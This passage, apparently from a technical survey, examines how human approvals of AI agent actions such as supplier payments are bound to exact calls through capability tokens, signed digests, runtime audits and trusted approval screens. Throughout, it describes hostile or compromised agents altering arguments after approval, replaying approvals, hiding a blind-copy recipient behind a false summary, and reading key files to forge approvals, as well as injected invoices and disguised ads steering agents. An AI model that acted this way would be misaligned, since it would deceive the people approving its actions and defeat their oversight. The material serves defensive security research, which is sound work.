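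Branches in a plan also give outsiders some influence over the agent's actions. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent into the branch for dismissing such notices and on to another website. The agent ran only steps that the planner had written, but the advertisement determined which ones. Similarly, if the plan is to pay €400 for ten boxes or €320 for eight, and the agent takes the number of boxes from the supplier's message, the supplier could determine which amount the agent pays.

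### Authority for each call

Other designs let the model propose calls as it goes, but require separate authority for each one. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), published in November, describes one such system, AgentCap. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine checks the call, the purpose and the agent's record, and issues a signed token if everything passes. Every call must go through a gateway outside the agent's reach, which verifies the token just before the tool runs.

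The example policy for sending money issues a token that lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold a valid permission to check the balance, and the recipient cannot come solely from untrusted text. AgentCap refuses to pay a bank account that appears only in the invoice, but allows the payment if the account also appears in the supplier file and the policy's author marked that file as trusted.

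An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. The new token covers the same action and resource, and it cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original. Each delegation must reduce the number of further delegations allowed.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
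| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once, so small differences may be due to chance. Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the text of the agent's reply, which AgentCap does not control. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy left unprotected. The researchers wrote their policies from the benchmarks' tool descriptions and, for AgentDojo, its task descriptions. The studio would have less information for writing a policy, because it cannot list every future task.

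AgentCap's token is also less specific than the Lindner capability. Its fields include the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, but not the payee or amount. The policy engine checks the payee before issuing the token, and the system relies on trusted software to send the same payee to the tool. The example policy doesn't restrict the amount, so an inflated invoice from Lindner would pass.

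AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which falls by 30% after a refused call. With the default settings, one refusal lowers a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56. The example policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone. A malicious invoice that triggered one refused call could therefore delay the studio's other payments.

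In July, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposed a stricter design that requires authority for each part of a call. A payment involves decisions about the tool, the payee, the amount and whether to pay now. Text that an outsider could have written cannot directly determine any of these. Trusted code may take a value from such text, check it and release it for one named field. The €400 on the invoice could fill the amount field, but it could not be used to set the payee or mark the payment as approved.

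The software admits a call in six steps:

1. It writes the call in a canonical form, a single agreed way to write it down, as part of a record called a manifest.
2. It checks the authority behind each protected field.
3. It checks that trusted code has authorized the exact effect, such as the precise changes to a set of files.
4. It checks for permission to act at this moment, including permission to retry.
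5. It uses up that permission, so that a second call cannot use it.
6. It runs the call through the controlled tool.

Every authorization refers to the same manifest, so permission for one payment cannot be combined with the details of another. In 400 runs of coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no action without the required authority. The agent completed the task safely in 231 runs. Of the rest, 73 produced output the software could not read, 61 lacked authorization for the effect, and 35 ran as authorized but did not solve the task.

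Those 35 cases reflect a deliberate limit of the design, which checks whether an action is authorized but not whether it is wise. The design also depends on correct policies and on every action passing through the gate.

### What remains possible within the limits

If each approval became a capability and the agent had no other authority, the agent could do only what the manager's click allowed. This would nearly close the approval-execution gap for the choice of payee, but it seems less effective for the amount and the decision to pay.

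In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small formal language to test whether capabilities prevent confused-deputy attacks. They count a program as free of these attacks if, for every sensitive location, an outsider either cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly. They proved that capabilities stop attacks in which the outsider supplies the target, as at Tymshare. But a program that already has a capability can still write a value that an outsider chose, or use an outsider's input to decide which value to write.

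The studio's agent has both weaknesses. It holds a capability to pay Lindner, and the invoice can affect how much it pays and whether it pays at all. Setting an exact amount in advance prevents the invoice from changing how much the agent pays but, like any fixed plan, cannot adapt to a short delivery.

Rajani and colleagues show that a program can prevent all such attacks by tracking every influence on a value, including influences on which branch runs. But an invoice is meant to influence a payment, so a strict ban on outside influence would prevent the studio from paying invoices at all. Their formal language therefore lets programmers endorse particular exceptions. For example, the studio could endorse a rule that the amount must equal the order price multiplied by the number of boxes received. Someone at the studio still has to decide how much influence a supplier should have and which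 records to trust.

Willison worries about asking users to write such rules, and says he has trouble with security policies himself. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that one of their own policies made it impossible to delete a customer because two of its rules conflicted. Their analysis software detected the conflict before the policy went into use. Such software can find contradictory rules, but it cannot determine whether €400 is the right limit.

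A model could write the rules instead, as in Progent. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap's handwritten policies. Its rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated. Mellafe Zuvic objects to model-written policies because text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. CaMeL's privileged model avoids that problem because it does not read outside text.

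Taking the limits from an approved payment works better, but only when the manager approves a specific payment. "Allow payments to Lindner this afternoon" gives no amount, so someone still has to set a spending limit. People who find this tedious may set a very high one, just as some Claude Code users allowed every Python command. A capability for unlimited payments to anyone would recreate the original problem, since the invoice could again determine who gets paid.

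Several narrow capabilities can also combine to cause a large loss. Ten approvals of €400 for invented invoices would cost the studio €4,000, even though each payment stays within its limit. AgentCap can prevent an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions in the same session, but Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

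A capability can also outlast the reason for it, as when the manager cancels the order before the agent pays. Revocation helps if the cancellation automatically turns off the forwarder. A 30-second token shortens the risky period, but an agent can request a new one, and AgentCap's example policy does not check whether the order is still open. A macaroon caveat can require that check at the time of payment, but only if someone added it when creating the capability.

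## Binding an approval to one exact call with cryptography

European banks already have to tie a customer's approval to one particular payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who pays online normally proves their identity in at least two ways, for example with a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. For online payments, the regulation adds four requirements under the name dynamic linking:

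- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

A code for paying Lindner €400 therefore will not work for paying him €4,000 or for paying anyone else. Banks can choose the technology, and the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures, among others.

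The regulation also doesn't specify how to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority gives the IBAN, the international bank account number, as one possibility. For the studio, if someone changes the account in record 118, a code linked to the IBAN becomes invalid, but a code linked to the record number still works.

A customer can also approve several payments with one code. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* explains that the bank must then link the code to every payee, so that changing, adding or deleting a single IBAN invalidates the code. The regulation mentions only the total amount, however. Suppose the manager approves €400 for Lindner and €600 for a printer. Swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid.

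The EU is replacing these rules with a new regulation, but Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect that banks will not have to comply until the first half of 2028.

An amount and a payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but agents also send emails, delete files and run commands. An email has recipients, blind copies, a subject, a body and attachments, and a change to any of them could matter. An approval therefore has to cover every argument of the agent's call.

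### From a payment code to a signed call

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), which extends dynamic linking to any tool call. Every consequential call goes through a gateway outside the agent's reach. The gateway holds the bank login, and the agent holds only a token for its current session.

When the agent proposes the Lindner payment, the gateway first writes the call in canonical form. Simplified, the result might be:

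```
{"amount":"400.00","currency":"EUR","from":"main account",
 "invoice":"2291","payee":"Lindner's IBAN","tool":"create transfer"}
```

The fields are always in the same order and the amount always has two decimals. Otherwise, one program could write 400 and another 400.0, or put the payee first, and the same payment would have several digests. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a company's paper about its own gateway, gives an example in which three differently written requests to send one email have the same digest after conversion to canonical form.

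Converting too much to the same form is also dangerous. One of Fatmi's three requests had an extra space at the end of the message, and the conversion removed it. That space makes no difference in an email, but in a file name it could mean a different file. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a poor canonical form can defeat an approval, however good the hash function is. Two different calls may produce the same bytes, so an approval for one also works for the other. Or the approver's device and the gateway may write the same call differently, so the user approves one thing and the gateway reads another.

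ASU reduces these risks by giving each tool a fixed list of typed arguments. The gateway rejects any call with an unknown argument, and a call may contain only one amount and one currency. The full canonical form also includes the user, agent, session and expiry time, but never the agent's explanation of the call.

The gateway stores this form and computes its digest, h, with SHA-256. It then creates a challenge, the value that the phone will sign:

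c = H(tag, h, approval identifier, nonce, g)

H is again the hash function, and the tag marks the result as an ASU approval. The identifier and the nonce make this challenge different from every other one, even if the studio pays Lindner the same amount twice. The last value, g, is the digest of any wider permission the manager gives at the same time, and is empty for a single payment. ASU keeps the five values in named fields because, if it just joined them, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would give the same text as identifier 123 with nonce 45.

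The manager opens the approval page on a phone, which loads it directly from the gateway. The agent receives only the approval identifier. If the manager approves, the phone's passkey signs the challenge together with the address of the website that requested the signature. The gateway checks the signature with the manager's public key, checks the address, and keeps the signature as a receipt.

The agent then sends the gateway the identifier and asks it to run the call. In one atomic step, the gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed", and then runs the call it stored at the start. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs from h, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. Kodathala and colleagues report that the gateway's own work takes about 3.5 milliseconds for the request and 3.4 for checking the signature.

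### What fails when a step is missing

Each of these steps prevents a different failure in the studio's payment:

| Missing step | What could happen |
|---|---|
| An unambiguous canonical form | Two different payments have the same digest, so approval of one also permits the other |
| A digest of the whole call | The manager approves "a payment", and the agent pays €4,000 |
| An identifier and nonce in the challenge | The agent presents last month's signature for an identical payment this month |
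| A signature with a key that only the phone holds | Someone who can check approvals can also forge them |
| Single use | Lindner receives €800 |
| Execution of the stored call | The agent sends new arguments after the approval, and the gateway runs those |

Designers can enforce single use in different ways. Fatmi's gateway detects repeats by the call's digest alone. It received a million copies of one request and never executed the call twice. But a studio may have good reason to make the same call twice, such as sending a supplier the same reminder in March and April, and a gateway that checks only digests would treat the second as a repeat. ASU's approval identifier avoids this because the April reminder gets its own identifier.

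Designs also differ in when they use up an approval. Example code in lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin checks the expiry time, then the digest, and only then marks the nonce as used. A call with the wrong arguments therefore fails, but the approval stays valid for the right one. SUDP uses up the one-time value even if a later check fails. That gives an attacker only one attempt per approval, but after an innocent error the manager has to approve the payment again.

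The software must also apply the checks everywhere. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the documentation of a web publishing system, describes agent software that used a digest to detect whether an action had changed since the user reviewed it. The software made this comparison on one approval screen, but another screen didn't receive the digest. The same code could run an approved action after failing to record who had approved it. The developers changed both in August 2026.

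### What the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues analysed ASU with Tamarin, a program that tries either to prove a property of a protocol for any number of sessions or to find an attack that breaks it. They assumed a fully hostile agent that chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees all signatures, and can send the gateway any message.

They stated 53 lemmas, or precise claims, about seven versions of the protocol, and Tamarin reached the expected verdict on all of them. Not all 53 are proven guarantees of ASU, because some versions were weaker designs, and the researchers expected some of the claims about those to be false. For example, removing single use from ASU broke only the single-use property, and replacing the passkey with a shared secret key broke only the property that an outsider can verify who approved.

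The main results for ASU depend on three hypotheses:

- The user decides from the parts of the screen that the gateway generates, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- The page that requests the signature shows the same call that it asks the phone to sign.

| Proven property | Hypotheses it needs |
|---|---|
| Each approval leads to at most one execution | None of the three |
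| The user's phone signed the digest of the call that runs | Registration |
| Anyone with the public key can verify which digest the phone signed | Registration |
| The user approved the call that runs | All three |

Tamarin found an attack when the researchers dropped any one of the hypotheses. Without the registration hypothesis, the agent can register its own passkey and approve its own calls, so ASU requires a one-time code, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register the first passkey. Without the hypothesis about the user's decision, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice" and get the user to approve it. The signature is still valid and matches the payment that runs. Cryptography can prove what the phone signed, but whether the user understands what they are approving depends on the approval screen and how they read it.

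The model assumes that different calls never have the same canonical form. It covers the protocol but not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. It also does not cover cases where an agent reaches the bank by another route, such as a second copy of the login.

### Trials with changes after the approval

In scripted trials, a hostile agent attacked ASU and several weaker designs. Four of the attacks took place after the approval:

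- The agent changed the arguments.
- The agent used the same approval twice.
- The agent used an approval for a different recipient.
- Someone redirected a file link that the approved call relied on.

One simulated approver checked the main details on the screen but sometimes missed a difference. With this approver, all four attacks succeeded in every trial when the approval covered the session rather than the call, and none succeeded with ASU. A careless approver could still let the third attack through ASU by allowing similar calls in advance. One-time codes typed in from an app did not stop the agent from changing the arguments, because the codes are not tied to the call.

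ASU's success against changed arguments is almost inevitable, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge. If the gateway runs only the call it has stored, changed arguments cannot take effect. The trials show that the program does this, but they could not rule out a rare fault. Each condition had at most 20 runs with each simulated approver, and even with zero successful attacks in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. The proof is better evidence for the protocol than the trials, which are still a useful check on the code.

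The researchers also tested whether the phone adds protection but could not measure any. They compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted screen on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed because only ASU let the approver allow similar calls in future.

The result was null because the hostile agent had no control over its computer's screen in any trial. An agent that could run any program under the manager's account might be able to click Approve itself, and approving on a phone would prevent that. European payment law addresses a similar risk. The European Banking Authority says that the bank need not compute the code on the payer's device. However, when the payer uses a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the regulation requires measures to limit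 the damage if someone compromises it.

The phone's signature also serves as evidence if the studio and its bank later disagree about a payment. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal and not a standard, describes a common format for such evidence so that people outside the company that runs the agent can check it. A studio may not need the phone if its agent cannot control the screen and the studio never has to prove an approval to anyone else.

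### Ten agent runtimes

Most developers use a runtime for approvals rather than build their own system. A runtime is a toolkit that supplies much of the harness, including a way to pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes. They ran nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

They could measure binding in eight cases. A runtime passed if neither the function that resumes a paused agent nor an edit to the agent's saved state could change an approved call. It received a partial mark if only editing the saved state could change the call, and it failed if the resume function or another documented part of the runtime could. Edits by the approver did not count against it.

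| Runtime | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | It rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | It runs exactly the code that the user approved |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | The arguments stay on the tool's server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Someone who can edit the saved session can change the arguments |
| LangGraph | Fail | It runs whatever arguments the saved state contains when it resumes |
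| Agno | Fail | Its remote "continue" function accepts different arguments |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, approval hook | Fail, low severity | Another hook can change the arguments after the approval |

A pass means that the arguments stay fixed, but the approver may not have seen them. Whether a failure lets the agent itself change the call depends on who can reach the resume function. A developer can close several of these gaps by allowing only a trusted service to resume the agent. The manager cannot see any of these differences and presses the same Approve button in every case.

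In five runtimes, one approval could also be used twice, because restoring and resuming an earlier saved state ran the approved call again. The runtimes had recorded the approval in the saved state, so restoring the state also restored the unused approval. A nonce stored outside the saved state would have prevented this. After reading the code and documentation, the researchers concluded that no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could check. They were also able to test seven cases for a limit on the number of approval requests, and found no limit in any of them.

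*Loopjacking*, a 2026 paper by Adithyan Arun Kumar, had already reported that a call could be changed after approval in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.10 and on 3.1.3, the newest release they measured, and found that a call could still be changed on both. Version 3.1.3 does block a simple repeat of an approved call, whereas the 3.0 versions ran the call twice.

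Other projects have made more progress. According to Wang, OpenClaw has released a fix that rebuilds the whole operation and checks it again just before it runs. Developers who use LangGraph can block the attack that Arun Kumar tested, but they have to write their own authorization policy that stops anyone except the approver from changing a waiting action. Arun Kumar wrote a wrapper for Agno that checks the exact action, but the company had not released it as a feature.

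### Other designs that bind the whole action

ASU combines ideas that others had already published, and the designs differ mostly in who holds the keys. Microsoft's version, ADR 0030 in its Agent Governance Toolkit, also computes a digest of the canonical action, accepts an approval only once, and refuses the action if any check fails. It doesn't accept a language model's output as human approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested it and considered it the strongest of the outside designs. In their test, it refused an action that had been changed after approval because the digests no longer matched.

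They found one weakness in its canonical form, which writes decimal numbers the way Python does, so software in another language would compute a different digest for three of the five numbers they tried. The mismatch could block a legitimate payment but would not allow a false one. ADR 0030 also doesn't require the user's own signature, so its records are weaker evidence for an outsider than ASU's receipts.

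SUDP, designed by Yu and colleagues, goes further than ASU in protecting the bank login. A separate program, the custodian, stores the login encrypted. When the manager approves a payment, the phone produces a signature and also a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the login. Someone who copies the custodian's files while no approval is active therefore can't use the login. ASU's gateway can use its login at any time, so anyone who took over the gateway could make payments without the manager's approval. SUDP's custodian still has the decrypted login in memory during a payment, and protecting it then requires special hardware.

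Yu and colleagues also say that in all of these designs, nothing that matters to the decision may enter the action from elsewhere after the approval. The studio's original payment breaks this condition because a signature would cover only the words "record 118", not the account number stored there.

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user sees a cart on a trusted screen and signs it, typically with a key held in hardware. For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs limits in advance. Kodathala and colleagues tried to get around the signed terms, and AP2 rejected every attempt, partly because each amount is a single whole number and the software compares the merchant's identifier, not the name.

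The limits are less reliable when an agent makes several purchases. AP2 can enforce a total budget only if the company using it records each payment and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it.

Kodathala and colleagues summarize two other 2026 analyses that found further limits. Ke Jiang and colleagues modelled AP2 and three other payment protocols in Tamarin and found inconsistencies. Aviv and colleagues argue that a valid signature on an AP2 purchase does not guarantee that the purchase reflects what the user wanted. That criticism also applies to ASU and SUDP. If a misleading invoice persuades the manager to approve paying €400 for goods that never arrived, binding the approval does not stop the payment, because the payment matches what the manager approved.

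### Wang's token and the commit hook

Wang's Approval Token binds approvals in a coding agent that already has standing rules. The token is a keyed code computed from the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry time. A standing rule such as "any command beginning `npm run test`" has no exact arguments when the user approves it, so the token uses the rule's text instead. Before each call, Wang's software finds the rule that covers the call, recomputes the code from the call's details, and refuses the call unless a matching token exists.

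To test this, Wang took the recorded calls from 118 of the earlier Claude Code runs and checked which ones the token would have stopped.

| What went beyond the approval | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The agent used a rule from an earlier session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A test script read a file outside its standing rule | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
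| A hook added the notes to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| A description left out the file that a command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| The agent reached the network with another tool | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The token stopped every case in which the agent or session differed from the approved one. For the session test, Wang made up the earlier session's number because Claude Code's rules don't store one. The test therefore showed that the token detects a mismatch, but it didn't use a real approval carried over from one session to the next.

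A replay also can't show how an agent responds to a refusal. Wang ran six new sessions with the token active, three with a subagent and three with a rule from another session. The token blocked the forbidden calls in all six, but none of the agents finished its task. Wang did not test whether the token can block a subagent that lacks permission while allowing one that the user has authorized.

The result for the commit hook barely changed, and the difference between nine and eight could easily be due to chance. The token stopped only the run in which the agent had added a status command to the approved text.

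No improvement to the seven fields would stop the other eight runs. All seven can be the same whether or not the project has the hook, as with the two payments that have identical records. The code is then the same too, so any rule based only on those fields has to allow both commits or block both.

A stronger signature would not help either. If the developer had signed the command with ASU, the gateway would have run exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, and the hook would still have saved the notes. Preventing this would require finding out what the command will do before approving it, or restricting what it can do while it runs.

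### Who can read the key

Wang's software never includes the token's key in an approval, but it stores the key in a file that belongs to the same user account as the agent. The token's checks cover shell commands and web requests but not the agent's tool for reading files. An agent that found the file could therefore read the key and compute codes for calls that nobody had approved. Wang has not tested how easily this could happen and calls it the most important remaining gap in the argument for the token's security.

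Moving the key to a separate account or a hardware device would close that gap, but the program that checks the codes could still create them. A signature avoids this because the private key stays on the phone and ASU's gateway needs only the public key to check an approval. An agent that read the gateway's copy could not use it to create an approval.

Even with signed approvals, the studio has to protect three things: the private key, the list of registered public keys, and the bank login used to make payments. An agent that obtained the bank login could pay without any approval. Someone who replaced the manager's public key with their own could approve payments in the manager's name.

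### One approval for many calls

Exact approvals become tedious when the same kind of call occurs often. European payment law has exceptions for this. A customer can approve a series of payments with the same amount and payee, and the bank may then skip the full check for the later ones. A customer can also add a payee to a list of trusted beneficiaries without fixing the amount.

ASU has a comparable option called "allow similar". The gateway builds the grant from the approved call and includes the grant's digest in the challenge as the value g, so the phone signs the limits as well. An amount may vary up to a cap, and free text may vary up to a maximum length. Every other field, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, keeps its approved value. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time.

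For payments to Lindner, freeing a field would have these consequences:

| Field left free | What the studio gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, up to €400 | The agent can pay €320 for a short delivery | The agent can overpay a small invoice |
| Invoice number | One approval covers several invoices | The agent can pay an invented invoice |
| Payment reference, as short free text | The agent can write "March paper order" | The agent can disclose something in the text |
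| Payee's account | One approval covers every supplier | The agent can pay a stranger |

In ASU, the manager could free the amount and the reference. Freeing the account would remove the main protection that dynamic linking provides.

If a grant allows n payments of up to a each and a total of T, the agent can spend at most the smaller of n × a and T. For example, with three payments of up to €400 and a total limit of €1,000, the agent can spend at most €1,000. Without the total limit, it could spend €1,200. Verification with Tamarin confirmed that the agent can't exceed the approved amount in one payment or the approved number of uses.

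Free text has no comparable limit, and a few hundred characters can hold a list of the studio's unpaid bills. Kodathala and colleagues left free text out of their model, so their proof doesn't cover it. The studio could keep the reference fixed or have the gateway generate it from the invoice number.

A grant also lets one careless approval do more harm. In the trials, one simulated approver often clicked without reading. With this approver, the attack that redirected a call to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time when each request needed an answer and 70% of the time with ASU's grants, because one careless click also allowed later calls. With a more attentive simulated approver, grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero, because the grant fixed the recipient and left the approver fewer chances to overlook a change.

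A signature on a grant also proves less than one on an exact approval. The studio can show only that the manager's phone signed the limits and that the payment falls within them, not that the phone signed a payment of €320 for invoice 2291.

If the manager knows the payments in advance, signing them as a batch avoids these losses. SUDP lets the user sign an ordered list of exact operations at once. On Friday the manager could approve ten invoices with a single signature, and moving even one euro from one supplier to another would invalidate the signature. The manager still has to read ten payments, and the list can't include an invoice that arrives on Saturday. Grants are more useful for those later payments, provided the payee stays fixed and the total is small enough that the studio could afford to lose it.

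## Showing the approver what will run

Binding ensures that the gateway runs the call the manager's phone signed, but it doesn't ensure that the manager knew what that call would do. Suppose the screen shows "Pay €400.00 to Lindner Paper" while the stored call pays €4,000 to a stranger. The digest matches, the signature is valid, and the gateway pays the stranger. The studio may be worse off than if there were no signature, because the bank has evidence that the manager authorised the payment.

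### What you see is what you sign

The same problem arose earlier with digital signatures on documents. A signature covers the bytes of a file, but the signer reads what a program displays from those bytes. If a contract has a field that the program fills in when it opens the file, two people can see different prices in the same validly signed file. Weng cites a 2002 warning about signed documents by Kain, Smith and Asokan, and a 2008 paper by Jøsang and AlFayyadh on ensuring that "what you see is what you sign", which means that the screen must faithfully represent the signed content.

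Banks and makers of hardware wallets (small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) meet the requirement with a separate display. A secure chip sends the transaction details straight to the device's screen, so malware on the computer cannot alter them.

Weng gives two reasons why this is harder for agents. First, the agent would normally write the summary, but it is also the component under suspicion. Second, a bank transfer is easy to read once decoded, whereas it may be hard to tell what a shell command will do from reading it.

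### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from an offline wallet. Their screens showed the intended destination, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, but the transaction they signed gave the money to thieves.

Bybit was the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, and the theft was the largest in the industry's history, McGrath reported that day in *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history* (2025). The loss was more than $1.4 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

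*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the wallet required at least three people to sign. Additional signers protect against one careless or dishonest employee, but they add little protection when everyone relies on the same false display.

The signers also had hardware devices for checking the transaction. Communications of the ACM, citing one analyst, reports that they approved it without verifying the full details on them. No AI agent was involved, but the manager is in the same position as Bybit's signers when an agent writes its own approval screen.

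### Approval screens that misdescribe the call

In 2025 the security company Checkmarx showed that a compromised coding agent could display a harmless summary while running a different command, an attack it called Lies-in-the-Loop. Weng reports that the vendors Checkmarx informed considered the attack outside the threats they defend against.

Kodathala and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the software that developers use to build approval screens. They tested the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's server can use it to ask the user a question through a form. Two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, produced identical questions, and both ran after the user accepted. Under the standard, developers are already supposed to use another method for sensitive requests. The sample approval card for Google's AP2 shows the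 payee's name, but the software checks the payee's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on the card.

OpenClaw's approval card makes invisible characters visible, limits the length of the text and hides secrets. Most of the other runtimes in the audit leave the approval screen to the developer.

### Properties of a trusted display

A trusted display is an approval screen generated from the call itself, not from the agent's description. Taking the text from the call is only the first requirement, because an agent also chooses many of the values in the call and can choose them to mislead. ASU's screen has these properties:

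| Property | How ASU provides it | What could happen at the studio without it |
|---|---|---|
| The text comes from the call | The gateway writes the screen from the canonical form | The agent describes a payment to a stranger as a payment to Lindner |
| Different calls look different | Each value appears with its type, and text appears in quotation marks | Two suppliers named Lindner Paper produce the same screen |
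| Hidden characters are visible | The gateway replaces them with visible codes, shortens long values and adds a warning | Part of an email to a supplier is out of sight |
| Every recipient appears | The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path | The manager misses a second recipient |
| The agent's words stay separate | The explanation is in a closed box labelled untrusted, and names chosen by the agent have their own section | The words "verified by the bank" look like the gateway's own |

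The second property is injectivity, which means that different calls always produce different screens. ASU's developers test this with automatically generated calls.

However, a difference on the screen is useful only if the manager notices it, and few people would spot a one-digit change in an account number. ASU therefore also warns about new recipients, since "First payment to this account" is much easier to act on than a string of 22 digits.

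An accurate screen can also be useless if the call contains too little information. A screen generated from the studio's original call could correctly display "Pay €400.00 to supplier record 118", but the manager could not judge whether that was right. The gateway could look up Lindner's account number and show it, provided the number also becomes part of the signed call.

### A blind copy to a stranger

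In the main example in Kodathala and colleagues' study, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent prepares the email, adds a blind copy to an address it controls, and describes everything except the copy.

An approver who sees only the agent's description has nothing to object to. ASU's trusted display names both addresses in its title and notes that there are two recipients. The researchers gave each version to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted display. One model wrote that the action "matches the user's request exactly", then refused the same email because of the extra recipient.

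A screen showing only the sender, main recipient and subject would also have looked correct, so a partial display would not have been enough. In a wider test with an honest agent description and an imperfect simulated approver, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time with the full display.

### Results with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of forged descriptions using 609 combinations of an ordinary AgentDojo task and an attack. In each one, the agent said it was carrying out the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. A program acted as the approver.

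| Simulated approver | What it saw | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compares carefully | The agent's own text | 0.54 |
| Compares carefully | The trusted display | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | The agent's own text | 0.54 |
| Believes the agent's text | The trusted display with the agent's explanation | 0.54 |
| Believes the agent's text | The trusted display without the explanation | 0.05 |

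The remaining 0.03 came entirely from actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page.

The careful approver is better than any person could be because it already has the screen the correct call would produce and compares every detail with it, so 0.03 is a best case. In the scripted trials, the approver that sometimes misses a difference let through every forged description on the agent's own card and 0.10 of those on ASU's card. Its error rates were assumed rather than measured in people.

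The last two rows support removing the agent's explanation altogether. The explanation can help a manager who wants to know why the agent thinks a payment is due, but an "untrusted" label protects only someone who takes it seriously. It seems safer to leave the explanation off the approval screen for payments and let the manager ask for it separately.

### Results with model approvers

The 15 models came from nine vendors and included several of the newest available in October 2026. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, with the agent's description alone, with the trusted display, and with the trusted display minus the explanation.

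The models caught 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted display. Even the best model caught only 52% from the description, while the weakest caught 90% from the display. The models never caught an extra recipient, a forged description or hidden text from the agent's description alone, because it contained no trace of them. But they caught 96% of the attacks that used a lookalike web address, because the agent's description repeated the address.

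The models seldom followed the agent's explanation when the trusted fields were also present. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The simulated approver that always believes the agent therefore doesn't describe these models well, although it may describe some people.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the trusted display, compared with none when they saw the description. This was mostly because many of the test messages had dummy text such as "report placeholder" as their body, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the models objected to it. Without those 88, the rate would have been 2%. If every attack refusal that mentioned the dummy text were counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

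Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show how often a manager would notice the blind copy.

### The Verifiable Action Card

When an agent operates a web browser, the approval screen can also mislead the user because an attacker may have written the text on the page. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to a stranger. If the approval screen copies that label, the user sees a request to save a draft, even if the agent is honest.

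The approval card takes its information from the form that the browser is about to submit. It shows the action, recipient, amount and destination in the browser's own window frame, where the web page cannot draw anything. Deny is the default. The software also warns the user if their request never mentioned the recipient or the amount. Just before sending the form, it checks that the recipient and amount are still the ones the user approved.

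Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, with several models and a simulated user:

| Approval | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

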